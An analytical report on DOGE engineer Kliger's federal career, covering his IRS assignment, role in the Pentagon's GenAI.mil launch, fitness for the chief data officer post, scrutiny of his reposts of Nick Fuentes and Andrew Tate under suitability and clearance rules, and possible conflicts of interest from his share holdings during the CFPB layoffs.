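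Kliger arrived at the IRS in mid-February. *DOGE Agent* (2025), a profile by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, cites Reuters in calling him the first DOGE member to meet the agency's officials. On 17 February, Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Memo Sets Stage for Musk Adviser to Access Taxpayer Data* (2025) described a draft agreement that would have given him unlimited access to taxpayer data and included debugging, testing and programming among his duties. Senior IRS executives resisted. The version Kliger signed two days later assigned him to the agency for 120 days to improve its software and restricted his access to taxpayer information, Layne reported for Reuters.

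He and Sam Corcos, another DOGE member, reportedly went on to plan a single interface through which software could reach all of the agency's databases. Of his work in 2025, this most resembles the federated architecture he later oversaw at the Pentagon, although planning such an interface is very different from running one. The IRS also lost about 25,000 employees, roughly a quarter of its workforce, in the first half of the year. Many of them took buyouts or retired early under government-wide programmes, and no published source links the total to Kliger's decisions.

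Kliger became a permanent OPM employee on 18 February, and the next day he had guidance to approve at Agriculture and an agreement to sign with the IRS. He worked in more agencies in a few months than most officials do in a career, but he rarely stayed long enough to deal with the results of his work.

### GenAI.mil and the Drone Dominance Program

Kliger joined the Pentagon's DOGE team in December 2025. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, went live on 9 December with a government version of Google's Gemini as its first model. Later that month the Pentagon announced that it would add Grok, from Musk's company xAI, and in February 2026 it announced that it was adding ChatGPT. Staff use the models for tasks such as research, drafting documents and analysing images, some of which involve sensitive but unclassified material. About a million people had tried the platform by February, roughly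 a third of the staff Hegseth wanted it to reach.

The dates support the more modest of the trade press's accounts of Kliger's part in the launch. A platform for three million people needs contracts, security approvals and account management, and most of that work must have been done before December. *Exhibit E* lists him at OPM until 27 December, almost three weeks after the launch, and does not include the Pentagon among the other agencies where he worked. The exhibit is incomplete, since it also omits the consumer bureau, and he could have worked on the platform while still at OPM. But if he did arrive in December, he came too late to direct much of the preparation.

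The evidence shows only that Kliger helped launch GenAI.mil. The Pentagon called his role critical but has not described a system he designed or a decision he made. His official biography does not mention GenAI.mil, which would be a strange omission if he had run the launch of a platform the department was so keen to advertise.

There is even less on Kliger's role in the Drone Dominance Program, a plan to spend about $1 billion on cheap American-made attack drones that fly into their targets and explode. In each round of the programme, military operators test competing companies' drones, and the Pentagon orders from the best performers. It expects to buy more drones at a lower price each time. It planned to order about 30,000 in the first round, in early 2026, at around $5,000 apiece. DefenseScoop, paraphrasing the Pentagon, reported that Kliger "had a hand in" the programme. That could describe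 almost any role, and it adds little to his case for a post in data management.

### His record against the statutory list

| Experience the law lists | What Kliger could point to in March 2026 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | About five years of engineering at Databricks; plans for linking IRS databases | Well |
| Governance and data standards | No known job setting standards for an organisation | Poorly |
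| Collection | Nothing specific | Unclear |
| Analysis | A computer science degree and work on large data systems | Fairly well |
| Protection | OPM's basic training; an IRS assignment with limits on taxpayer data | Weakly |
| Use | Plans for AI tools to review grants; some part in GenAI.mil | Fairly well |
| Dissemination | No known work on publishing government data | Poorly |
| De-identifying confidential data | Nothing specific | Unclear |

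The gaps may partly reflect how little has been published about his years at Databricks. An engineer there could easily have built tools for controlling access to data or masking personal details, so a fuller account of his work might improve several rows of the table. But the law requires "demonstrated" experience, and the Pentagon was responsible for demonstrating it. The department highlighted an AI platform and a drone programme instead.

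Kliger's experience looks thin, but a court would probably find it sufficient if the question ever reached one. The statute does not require equal strength in every area, and judges seldom second-guess an agency head's view of a candidate's merits.

### Conlin, Spirk and Martell

Earlier holders came to the job with far longer careers. Michael Conlin, the first, had spent decades in information technology and had been a senior technologist at DXC Technology, which runs computer systems for large organisations. Like Kliger, he came from industry, but he was used to customers with old systems and many layers of management.

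David Spirk's background was more relevant to the job. He was a former Marine with a career in military intelligence, and he had been chief data officer of US Special Operations Command, where he dealt with reluctant data owners on a smaller scale. The Pentagon published a department-wide data strategy in October 2020, about four months after he took over.

Craig Martell is the obvious precedent for recruiting from Silicon Valley, though the comparison is looser because he held the more senior post of Chief Digital and AI Officer. He had led machine learning work at Dropbox and LinkedIn before joining Lyft. He also had a doctorate in computer science and had taught for years at the Naval Postgraduate School, so he had some familiarity with the military before taking the post.

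Kliger was about 26 and had fewer years of full-time work than any of the three. As far as is known, he had never managed a large organisation or held a data governance post. His technical knowledge was probably more current than Conlin's or Spirk's, because he had built data systems until the month he entered government.

### An engineer or a data manager?

Officials with long experience had not solved the Pentagon's data problem. Spirk was in office when Hicks issued the data decrees in 2021, and three years later the Defense Innovation Board still found that access to data was the main obstacle. It would be reasonable to conclude that the department had enough people who knew how to write a data strategy but too few who could make two systems exchange data.

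An engineer has an advantage in that work. When a military service replies that its old database cannot export radar recordings, a career manager may have to take its word or commission a study. An engineer who has spent years moving data between systems can ask to see the database and may find that the export takes an afternoon. Kliger could also discuss technical details directly with the AI companies' engineers, and he had no old loyalties to a service or a weapons supplier. The Agriculture emails show that he could get senior officials to act within days, which was the pace Hegseth wanted.

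The same emails are also the best argument for appointing a data manager. Kliger set a deadline before he knew what the work involved, and Moaney had to explain that the information he wanted was buried in the text of individual grants. He gave her staff more time and then enlarged the task. A hasty reading of grants at Agriculture could cost a recipient money, but hastily releasing recordings at the Pentagon could expose how a ship detects aircraft, and the release could not be undone.

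The services also often refuse to share data for reasons unrelated to software, such as a promise to an ally, a privacy law or a supplier's contract. It takes experience to tell a real restriction from an excuse. Standards are useful only if somebody maintains them for years, and Kliger's year of short assignments had taught him how to start projects rather than maintain them.

On balance, Kliger was a reasonable choice to drive AI projects but a weak one for the fourteen duties in the statute. The Pentagon could have put him in charge of the pace-setting projects under another title and designated a career data manager as chief data officer. The doubt about his employment status would then not have mattered, because section 3520's bar on political appointees applies only to the chief data officer.

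## The social media posts and the objection to them

Reuters opened its report on the appointment with Kliger's activity on X from more than a year earlier. *Staffer with Musk’s DOGE amplified white supremacists online* (Reuters, 2025) first brought the posts to wide notice on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after he entered government. The posts date from October 2024 to January 2025, and Kliger was still an engineer at Databricks for nearly all of that time.

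### Two reposts and Kliger's own words

Nick Fuentes is an American white supremacist with a large online following. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter have banned him at times for hate speech. On 4 December 2024 he mocked another user's post praising a photograph of an apparently white couple with two light-skinned children and a dark-skinned baby. Fuentes wrote disparagingly of "adopted Black kids" and used "huzz", an insulting slang word for women. Kliger reposted this and later withdrew the repost, but Reuters found a copy in the Internet Archive. Reuters could not establish who the people in the photograph were, so it is not known whether the baby was adopted. Some later accounts got details wrong. The Daily Beast's *Musk DOGE Staffer Caught Reposting White Supremacist Nick Fuentes* describes the couple as having three Black children.

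Andrew Tate is a British-American former kickboxer and influencer who calls himself a misogynist. Romanian prosecutors were investigating him at the time for human trafficking and other offences, and he denied wrongdoing. In the post that Kliger shared, Tate told foreigners to "respect British culture, standards of hygiene and social norms" or leave, and threatened to revoke the visas of those who attracted several complaints.

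Kliger's own remark came in November 2024, when New York Mayor Eric Adams was considering closing a migrant shelter. Kliger replied to a post about it that the city should leave the migrants there for a few more months, because it would be "much more convenient to deport them all if they are in one spot".

He also wrote essays in his online newsletter defending two of Trump's nominees, Matt Gaetz and Pete Hegseth. The essay on Gaetz, a former congressman who had been under investigation for sex trafficking, was subtitled "How the Deep State Destroys Its Enemies". According to the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *Racists, January 6 Insurrectionists, and Conspiracists Take Top Positions*, Kliger claimed that CIA agents had framed Gaetz.

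The same group, which monitors the far right, examined more of Kliger's account than Reuters had described. It found reposts of Jack Posobiec, whom it calls the originator of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, of Trump's former national security adviser Michael Flynn, and of the accounts Libs of TikTok and End Wokeness. One repost was a sympathetic video of a man crying at the news that Trump had pardoned participants in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Several of these accounts have millions of followers on the American right, so the longer list mainly shows where Kliger stood politically. It might also include a second white supremacist, which would justify Reuters' use of the plural, but only if one accepts the group's labels, which are inconsistent. The group calls End Wokeness "far-right" in one paragraph and "white nationalist" in another.

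### Who objected, and what Kliger answered

The objection to the appointment came mainly from news reports. Reuters quoted no politician, campaigner or former official against it, and the trade press did not mention the posts. The closest to a named critic is the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, which wrote about a group of appointees roughly a year before Kliger got the Pentagon job. It argued that such appointments were a sign that the administration "no longer considers white supremacy or racism disqualifying".

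In February 2025, Kliger did not answer several emails and texts from Reuters, and a spokeswoman for OPM, where he worked, declined to comment. After Reuters sent its last request on a Thursday evening, his X account was no longer publicly visible.

In March 2026, Kliger told Reuters by email, "The suggestion that I support 'bigots,' 'extremists,' or white supremacists is categorically untrue." He did not deny or explain the reposts in the quoted statement. The Pentagon did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for more comment.

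No critic set out the objection step by step, but it seems to rest on three claims:

1. By reposting Fuentes and Tate, Kliger endorsed what they wrote.
2. A person with those views should not be in charge of the Pentagon's data and AI projects.
3. The government's checks should have caught the posts, or somebody should have weighed them before he got the job.

### Is a repost an endorsement?

One reply to the objection is that a repost is not necessarily an endorsement. Journalists and researchers often repost things they dislike, and people can repost something out of amusement or contempt as easily as agreement. The context usually makes the reason clear.

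Here the context mostly favours the critics. Fuentes was making a joke at a family's expense, and people who share a joke usually find it funny. Reuters does not mention any comment from Kliger distancing himself from either post. The Tate post also fits well with what Kliger himself wrote about migrants. Kliger probably knew who Fuentes was, since Fuentes's dinner with Trump in November 2022 was widely reported.

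None of this shows that Kliger supports white supremacy. Reuters describes one repost of Fuentes, and a person can laugh at a cruel joke while rejecting the politics of whoever made it. Kliger withdrew the repost and closed his account, but either action could reflect regret or caution. The reposts are fair evidence that he enjoyed or agreed with two unpleasant posts but poor evidence of anything broader, and his denial may well be true.

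Kliger wrote the remark about the shelter himself, so it needs no such interpretation and shows more about what he thought than either repost does. Oddly, it had almost disappeared from the coverage by the time of his appointment. The updated 2026 Reuters report names Fuentes and Tate but describes Kliger's own words only as "some controversial comments".

### Do such views matter in this job?

The job, as described in the Pentagon announcement quoted by GovCIO Media & Research, does not require judging people by race, sex or origin, and a connection between two databases works the same way regardless of who builds it.

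Besides data on ships and radar, the Pentagon keeps personnel, medical and family records on millions of people, many of them Black and some of them immigrants. The chief data officer has a say in who may use those records and for what. AI adds to the concern because a model trained on past promotions can repeat whatever bias went into them, and somebody has to care enough to look for it. Of everything Kliger posted, the remark about the shelter is the closest to the job, since it is about how useful it is to know where people are.

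The objection to Kliger's posts is about risk. No published evidence shows that he treated anyone differently because of race or sex in any of his government jobs, and the pace-setting projects he oversaw mostly concerned fighting, intelligence and office software. The objection would have been much stronger if the Pentagon had put him in charge of recruitment.

A second reply is that the First Amendment protects what people say in private life. It protects public employees only up to a point. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts weigh the employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on matters of public concern against the government's interest in running an effective service. In *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), the Court sided with a clerk in a Texas constable's office who had lost her job for saying, after the attempt on President Reagan's life,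 that she hoped the next one would succeed. It did so partly because she had no policy-making role and little contact with the public. Employees with more authority have to be more careful about what they say.

Kliger spoke as a private citizen about immigration, a matter of public concern, but few civil servants have as much authority as the official who oversees the Pentagon's data. The Constitution may limit what the government can do to an employee for his opinions, but it did not require Hegseth to choose Kliger. If the department had turned him down over the posts, a court would probably have let the decision stand.

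Another reply to the objection is that only competence counts. The principle is reasonable, and it would be a strong defense of the appointment if Kliger had been the outstanding candidate, but his thin experience outside engineering makes that doubtful.

### What a suitability review can consider

The third claim, about the checks, depends on their purpose. In a suitability review, the government examines whether a person's character and conduct make them fit for federal employment. The rules are in part 731 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the version in force when Kliger was appointed came from OPM's *Suitability and Fitness* (2024).

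The review has a closed list of nine factors:

- misconduct or negligence in a job;
- criminal conduct;
- a material, intentional false statement or fraud in the hiring process;
- dishonest conduct;
- excessive drinking that would interfere with the work or endanger people or property;
- illegal drug use;
- knowing acts designed to overthrow the US government by force;
- a law or regulation that bars the person from the position;
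- violent conduct.

An official must find something on the list before considering how serious and recent it was, how old the person was at the time, what the job involves and whether the person has reformed. Lawful posts, however offensive, are not on the list, but they could matter indirectly if an applicant lied about them on a form.

How the rules applied to Kliger depends on his employment status, which is unclear. Most civil servants are in the competitive service, which agencies fill through open competition. Jobs in the excepted service are outside those hiring rules.

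| Kind of appointment | Review under part 731 | Could lawful posts count against him? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive service, or career senior executive | Suitability determination | No. Officials may consider only the nine factors |
| Excepted service, nonpolitical | Fitness determination, with the nine factors as a minimum | Only if the Pentagon had added a factor that covered them and was relevant to the job |
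| Political | None | Not under these rules |

The law on chief data officers requires a nonpolitical employee, so Kliger should have been in one of the first two rows. If he was a political appointee, part 731 did not apply to him. That would be slightly absurd, because one of the nine factors is a legal bar on employing the person in the position. This factor seems to cover a political appointee in a post that Congress reserved for nonpolitical employees, but the rules exempt political appointees from the review that would apply it.

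OPM had considered going further. In January 2023, under Biden, it proposed replacing the factor on overthrowing the government with four new ones. These covered acts meant to overthrow a federal, state, local or tribal government; force or intimidation meant to deny people their constitutional rights; attempts to indoctrinate or incite others in support of an illegal act; and active membership in a group that the person knows has an unlawful aim. OPM received 3,587 comments through the government's website, about 3,500 of them copies of a single form letter. Some commenters feared that officials would use the new factors against people who had protested at school board meetings, prayed outside an abortion clinic, marched for Black Lives Matter or posted about the pandemic.

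OPM replied that the four factors were never meant to cover speech protected by the First Amendment. But it dropped them all, citing the concerns about clarity and noting that the factor on criminal conduct already overlapped with them. Even the wider version would not have applied to Kliger, because mocking a family for adopting a child does not further an illegal act and reposting someone does not make him a member of a group.

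The rules have changed since he left. From 30 July 2026, OPM can seek the removal of established employees for conduct after their appointment. OPM's September manual lists ten suitability factors, including a new one for neglecting financial or legal obligations such as filing tax returns. The list still does not mention extremist speech, and OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026) tells agencies that conduct which fits none of the factors "is not a suitability case".

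### Clearances and the use of public posts

A security clearance is a separate decision about whether a person may have access to classified information. *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (SEAD 4), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the standards. They apply to employees, contractors and consultants, so a political appointee at the Pentagon has to meet them too.

Of the thirteen guidelines in Directive 4, Guideline A, on allegiance to the United States, deals with extremism. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, the guideline can count against someone who has "association or sympathy" with people who advocate or use force or other illegal means to overthrow or influence the government. It also covers attempts to stop others from exercising their constitutional rights. To apply it to Kliger, an official would have to show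 that Fuentes advocates force or illegal means, and then make the difficult case that reposting a joke about adoption amounts to sympathy with that part of his politics.

Guideline E, on personal conduct, is broader and covers questionable judgement in general. Under Directive 4, officials must also resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which gives them far more discretion than the nine suitability factors do. An official could reasonably have asked Kliger why he reposted Fuentes and whether he would do it again, but refusing him a clearance on that ground alone would have been harsh. Because Reuters has already published the repost, a foreign spy could hardly use it for blackmail, which is a common worry about embarrassing conduct.

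Investigators may not have looked at Kliger's posts, because agencies do not have to use social media in clearance investigations. Directive 5, which Director of National Intelligence James Clapper signed in May 2016, lets them collect publicly available material if the head of the agency decides to, according to ODNI's announcement, *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016). Investigators may not ask for passwords or require people to open up private material, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Using Social Media in Background Investigations* (2016).

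Once Kliger's account was closed to the public, an investigator following Directive 5 could not have asked him to reopen it. This restriction made little difference because Reuters' story and the Internet Archive's copy of the repost were still public. For a less prominent candidate, closing the account before anyone copied the posts might be enough to keep them from investigators.

### The stricter rule for troops

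People in uniform have less freedom. Lloyd Austin, Biden's defense secretary, ordered a review of extremism in the ranks after the attack on the Capitol, and in December 2021 the Pentagon revised DoD Instruction 1325.06. The revision contained the department's first rules specifically about troops' social media, according to Defense One's *Click 'Like', Get Punished Under Pentagon's New Anti-Extremism Policy* (2021). It bars troops from posting, liking or sharing content about extremist activities, or about groups that support them, "with the intent to promote or otherwise endorse" those activities.

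The Pentagon changed the instruction again under Hegseth, effective 9 June 2025. The clause on social media very likely survived. The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-21 (Handling Protest, Extremist, and Criminal Gang Activities)* (2025) cites the June change and has a clause almost identical in wording to the older text in American Veterans Vote's *DoD Extremist Activities definition* (2024).

The instruction does not cover civilians, so it never applied to Kliger, who was a civilian. Its full title refers to "Members of the Armed Forces", and the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Department of Defense Efforts to Address Ideological Extremism* (2022) treats it as a rule for military personnel. The U.S. Army acknowledges that commanders can sometimes prohibit activities that the Constitution would protect "in a civilian setting".

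If it had, and a young lieutenant had reposted Fuentes on the same day, a commander would first have had to identify an extremist activity. The Army defines six kinds, and most involve violence, terrorism, lawbreaking or overthrowing the government. The closest to the Fuentes post is "advocating widespread unlawful discrimination", but a sneer at one family falls some way short of that. The commander might have had a stronger case arguing that Fuentes's followers are a group that supports such discrimination, and that the repost promoted them. The commander would then have had to prove intent.

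John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman in 2021, treated liking a post as advocacy. "The physical act of liking is, of course, advocating, right?" he told reporters, in remarks that The Blaze took from Defense One. On that view, it would be no defence to say that a repost isn't necessarily an endorsement. But the written rule makes intent a separate requirement.

The lieutenant would probably be counselled rather than formally punished. The Army requires commanders to notify security officials of any credible report or suspicion of extremist activities. It also tells them to step in early, mainly through counselling, even when the signs fall short of a violation. The civilian rules contain no comparable step. A soldier who used GenAI.mil could therefore have been questioned about a repost when the civilian overseeing the platform did not have to be, at least under this instruction. That seems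 backwards if the concern is influence over the department. However, the stricter rule exists to protect discipline within units, and Kliger did not command one.

### Marko Elez

The case of Marko Elez is the best guide to how the Trump administration treats such posts. Elez was another DOGE engineer and later co-founded Cathedral with Kliger. In early 2025 he was 25 and working at the Treasury, with access to a system that pays out trillions of dollars a year. *The Wall Street Journal* connected him to a deleted X account and asked the White House about it. He resigned on 6 February.

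The posts were far more explicit than anything Reuters found on Kliger's account. NPR's *Member of Elon Musk's DOGE team resigns after racist posts resurface* (2025) confirmed them through archived copies. In September 2024, the account's owner wrote, "Normalize Indian hate." Other posts that year called for a "eugenic immigration policy" and the repeal of the Civil Rights Act, and in one the writer boasted of having been "racist before it was cool". Elez did not reply to NPR's requests for comment.

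The next day Vice President JD Vance called for Elez's return, writing that he disagreed with some of the posts but did not think "stupid social media activity should ruin a kid's life". Trump agreed, and Musk, who had polled his followers on the question, promised to bring him back. *A 25-year-old DOGE staffer who resigned over racist posts is back* (Nolan, 2025) cites court filings showing that Elez was working at the Department of Health and Human Services from 5 March, less than four weeks after he resigned. He also had a post at the Department of Labor. His new access included a national directory of newly hired workers, data on unemployment insurance and the accounting system for Medicare and Medicaid payments.

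Reuters published its story about Kliger on the same day that Trump and Vance spoke up for Elez. By then the president had made it fairly clear that racist posts would not end a DOGE career, and there is no sign that Kliger came under pressure to resign. Blocking Kliger for something milder after Elez's return would have been inconsistent. This helps explain Kliger's appointment in March 2026 but does not justify it, because the decision about Elez may have been wrong.

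Vance wrote that if Elez turned out to be "a bad dude or a terrible member of the team", the government should fire him for that. This standard is sensible because it judges people on what they do at work, but somebody has to apply it. A federal official stated in a court filing that Elez had broken Treasury rules while working there by emailing an unencrypted spreadsheet of personal information to two other members of the administration without approval. He was nevertheless on the government payroll at the end of March, with access to several more sensitive systems.

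Other Pentagon officials have also faced scrutiny over their online posts. WHYY's *A Pentagon press secretary has history of pushing antisemitic, extremist theories* describes the online record of Kingsley Wilson, a department spokesperson. Republican Senator Deb Fischer called Wilson's comments "horrible". Reuters' reports on Kliger quote no senator criticizing him that strongly. *Hegseth Faith Adviser’s Shocking Vile Posts Revealed* (Latchem, 2026) reported in October that another senior aide had attacked minorities in old posts and questioned the legitimacy of American elections.

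### What is known of Kliger's own vetting

Very little is public about Kliger's security clearance. On 5 February 2025, two days before the story about him, a White House official told Reuters that Musk and his engineers had "appropriate security clearances". That remark was about the whole team and does not establish what clearance Kliger held or who had granted it. Reuters also could not determine how he had been selected.

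OPM made Kliger a permanent employee eleven days after the story appeared and waived the usual background investigation. Its managers almost certainly knew about the posts by then, because their own spokeswoman had declined to comment on them. OPM may still have investigated him, since part 731 requires an agency that appoints someone before starting an investigation to start it as soon as possible afterwards. The government's lawyers later argued in court that OPM had vetted its DOGE staff properly, but no published document gives the result for Kliger.

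The Pentagon may have done little checking of its own. When a nonpolitical employee moves between agencies without a break, the new agency generally has to accept the old one's investigation, unless the new job carries a higher level of risk. It must also accept the old one's favourable decision, with narrow exceptions such as conduct incompatible with the new job's core duties. Kliger appears to have moved straight from OPM to the Pentagon, so if OPM had approved him, the Pentagon might have relied on that.

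Kliger almost certainly needed a security clearance, since the AI projects he oversaw included intelligence work and a platform meant to run at every classification level. The Pentagon does not appear to have disclosed which clearance he had, or whether anyone there read the posts. Agencies rarely discuss individual clearances, so the lack of disclosure is not evidence that officials skipped a step.

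The complaint that the checks should have caught the posts is therefore the weakest part of the objection. By March 2026, anyone who searched for Kliger's name would have found the Reuters story. Officials had no grounds to reject him over the posts under the suitability rules, and at most a reason to ask questions under the clearance rules, so it was up to the people who chose him to decide whether the posts mattered.

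A more reasonable complaint is that none of those people explained the choice. The Pentagon could have said that officials had read the posts, asked Kliger about them and accepted his answer. It gave no such explanation when Reuters asked on the day of the appointment, and left Kliger to defend himself by email.

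## Share holdings and the duty to step aside

Officials had wide discretion over Kliger's posts but much less over his shares, because it is a crime for a federal employee to work on certain matters in which he has a financial interest. This law had already come up at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where ethics lawyers reportedly told Kliger in April 2025 to stay out of anything that could benefit his investments. A week later he was helping to lay off most of the bureau's staff, including those lawyers.

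### What section 208 forbids

The ban is in section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It covers political appointees and career staff alike, so the doubt about Kliger's employment status does not matter here. The Office of Government Ethics, which advises the executive branch on conflicts of interest, explains the terms in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009). An employee breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

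1. There is a "particular matter", meaning a decision or action focused on specific people or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". Awarding a contract counts, and so does a regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies. A safety rule for every employer in the country does not.
2. The employee takes part personally, either directly or by actively supervising a subordinate.
3. The employee takes part substantially, which means that the work is significant to the matter. Approving one critical step can be enough, but help with a side issue is not. A personnel specialist with $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation may still tell the investigators how many people they can hire.
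4. The matter has a direct effect on the employee's finances. There must be a close causal link, and it must not depend on speculative events or run through the economy as a whole.
5. The effect is predictable, in the sense that there is a real possibility of gain or loss. The amount is irrelevant.
6. The employee knows about the financial interest.

The interests that count as the employee's own include those of his spouse or minor child, an organisation that employs him, and anyone with whom he is negotiating for a job. Prosecutors do not have to show that he made any money.

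The Office of Government Ethics exempts investments that it considers too small or remote to influence anyone. Diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their value. Publicly traded shares are exempt only up to certain limits, which apply to the combined holdings of the employee, spouse and minor children.

| Kind of matter | Shares that count | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A contract, lawsuit or other matter with specific parties | Shares in the parties | $15,000 in total |
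| The same, when the employee also owns shares in affected companies that are not parties | Shares in all affected companies | $25,000 in total |
| A regulation or similar matter that affects a whole class of companies | Shares in all affected companies | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in total |

The first limit was $5,000 until the Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised it.

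Suppose an official is judging bids for a data contract. She owns $9,000 of shares in one bidder and her husband owns $4,000, for a total of $13,000, so she may continue. If the shares rise by a fifth, the couple's stake becomes $15,600, and once she knows this she must stop, get a waiver or sell at least $600 of the shares. If the price doesn't change but she also owns $8,000 of shares in a chipmaker that would supply the winner, the total is $21,000. That is under the second limit, so she may still judge the bids, but another $5,000 of shares in the chipmaker would disqualify her.

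Outsiders can rarely do this calculation because officials report their investments in broad ranges. NOTUS's *An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor* quotes a statement that the official's SpaceX shares were "well below the de minimis value exemption", but the official did not give their value.

### Disclosure, divestment, recusal and waiver

Disclosure is the first step, but it does not resolve a conflict of interest by itself. Senior officials file a public report that lists, among other things, each investment worth more than $1,000, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interests in property* requires. Many less senior employees with sensitive duties file confidential reports instead. An ethics lawyer checks the list for overlaps with the person's duties.

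Divestment, usually a sale, removes the conflict. An agency can order it when its own rules forbid the investment or when the conflict is substantial. An employee ordered to divest may be able to defer the tax on his gains, but only if he gets a certificate before he sells.

An employee who recuses himself keeps his shares but takes no part in the matter. He should tell whoever assigns his work, but in most cases he need not put anything in writing, so a proper recusal may leave no record.

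A waiver lets the employee keep the shares and do the work. He must first disclose the interest in full to the official responsible for his appointment. That official must then decide in advance and in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of his services. The agency must release a waiver to anyone who asks, but may black out some details.

### What Kliger owned

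Congress created the consumer bureau after the 2008 financial crisis to police lenders, credit cards, payment apps and similar services. Its employees may not own shares in companies on a list of "Prohibited Holdings", because the bureau can regulate those companies. Kliger was still on OPM's payroll, but federal employees on loan to another agency for more than 30 days come under that agency's ethics rules.

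Jake Pearson of ProPublica compared the list with Kliger's financial disclosure from January 2025 and published the results in two reports that spring. The table shows the main investments in the disclosure, excluding index funds and cash.

| Investment | Value in January 2025 | Barred at the bureau, according to ProPublica? |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks stock units | $1 million to $5 million | Not mentioned |
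| Tesla | $100,000 to $250,000 | Yes |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | $100,000 to $250,000 | Yes |
| Microsoft | $100,000 to $250,000 | Not mentioned |
| Robinhood, a share-trading platform | $100,000 to $250,000 | Not mentioned |
| Arm, a chip designer | $50,000 to $100,000 | Not mentioned |
| Apple | $15,000 to $50,000 | Yes |
| Berkshire Hathaway | $15,000 to $50,000 | Yes |
| Alibaba | $15,000 to $50,000 | Yes |
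| CBL, a property company | $15,000 to $50,000 | Not mentioned |
| Bitcoin | $15,000 to $50,000 | Yes |
| Solana, a cryptocurrency | $1,000 to $15,000 | Yes |

ProPublica's total of $715,000 is a maximum, calculated by adding up the top of each range. Adding up the bottom of each range gives about $261,000. Two of what ProPublica calls "seven barred companies" are cryptocurrencies, which were not on the bureau's list. In an August 2022 notice, the bureau told any employee who owned cryptocurrency to report it, step aside immediately from particular matters at the bureau and sell it within 90 days.

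The exemptions for small holdings would not have helped him much. His Tesla and Alphabet holdings were each at least four times the highest limit for a single company, and the exemptions do not cover cryptocurrency. They also do not cover shares that an employee holds in breach of his agency's rules, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited financial interests*. Under that provision, even $2,000 of forbidden stock can disqualify an employee.

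### From the warning to the layoffs

The bureau's ethics lawyers had twice told Kliger to identify any investments on the prohibited list. On 10 April 2025 they told him that he held some and must not take part in any work that could benefit the companies he had invested in. ProPublica's account of this warning relies on one anonymous person familiar with it. The White House did not answer questions about the warning and does not appear to have denied that the lawyers gave it.

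A district judge had blocked mass layoffs at the bureau in late March. On 11 April, the day after the warning, an appeals court partly lifted the block, allowing Russell Vought, the acting director, to dismiss employees found unnecessary for the bureau's legal duties after a "particularized assessment". Two days later Vought emailed a small group that included Kliger, with the subject line "CFPB RIF Work" (a RIF, or reduction in force, is a government layoff). Within hours the bureau's chief information officer wrote to Kliger and another DOGE aide, telling Kliger that he now had access to computer systems that "should allow you to do what you need to do".

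Layoff notices went out to more than 1,400 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees on 17 April. The plan would have cut the enforcement division from 248 people to 50, and the supervision division, which examines companies, from 487 to 50. In a sworn declaration, a member of the layoff team using the pseudonym Alex Doe stated that Kliger kept the team up "for 36 hours straight" to get the notices out, and was "screaming at people he did not believe were working fast enough". Doe's claim that Kliger managed the layoffs is second-hand, from colleagues. Lawyers for the employees' union filed the declaration to support the union's suit against Vought.

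The ethics officer and their whole team were among those laid off. On 25 April a bureau lawyer told the court they knew of nobody left there with the expertise to meet federal ethics requirements.

Kliger did not respond to ProPublica's calls and emails. The White House said that he "did not even manage" the layoffs and called the story "an outright lie". When ProPublica asked what he had done, a spokesperson answered that he had until 8 May, 90 days after he started, to sell his shares. That would mean he started on 7 February, about a month earlier than ProPublica reported.

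Bureau employees get 90 days to sell forbidden investments, but they have to stay out of matters affecting those investments in the meantime. The White House's 90-day answer therefore doesn't address whether Kliger had to step aside, and it suggests that the White House knew he still had some forbidden investments.

### Did he break the law?

Several ethics specialists thought Kliger had probably violated ethics rules. Don Fox, a former general counsel of the Office of Government Ethics, told ProPublica that it "looks like a pretty clear-cut violation". Kathleen Clark of Washington University in St. Louis expected destroying the bureau to have "a direct and predictable effect" on Kliger's investments. Richard Briffault of Columbia Law School pointed to the warning, which made it hard to argue that Kliger had acted by accident.

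Kliger clearly knew about the investments, because he had listed them himself. The emails and Doe's account are also fairly good evidence that he was personally involved. It is less clear whether his involvement was substantial. The government told the court that the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, and two other lawyers had decided which jobs to cut. On that account, Kliger only carried out their decision, and the rules do not count peripheral administrative work. But sending the notices ended people's jobs, and pushing a team to work through two nights to send them was hardly peripheral.

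The bigger difficulty is that the layoffs may not have been a particular matter at all. Under an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a Justice Department decision to put more resources into investigating white-collar crime is too general to be a particular matter. Shrinking the bureau's enforcement staff looks rather like the same decision in reverse, and none of the experts ProPublica quoted addressed this. A prosecutor could answer that the layoffs were focused on the 1,400 specific people who received notices. The prosecutor could also argue that the companies under the bureau's supervision are an identifiable class, although a class that stretches from mortgage lenders to Apple is much looser than meat packers.

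The causal link is also long, since fewer investigators would have to lead to fewer cases, then lower costs for companies, then higher share prices. It is most plausible for Apple, which had agreed in October 2024 to pay the bureau a $25 million penalty over its credit card, without admitting or denying the findings. Apple was worth roughly $3 trillion in the spring of 2025. If Kliger owned $50,000 of its shares, the maximum in his range, his portion of that penalty was about 42 cents. The amount doesn't matter legally, but a jury might doubt that 42 cents was a real financial interest.

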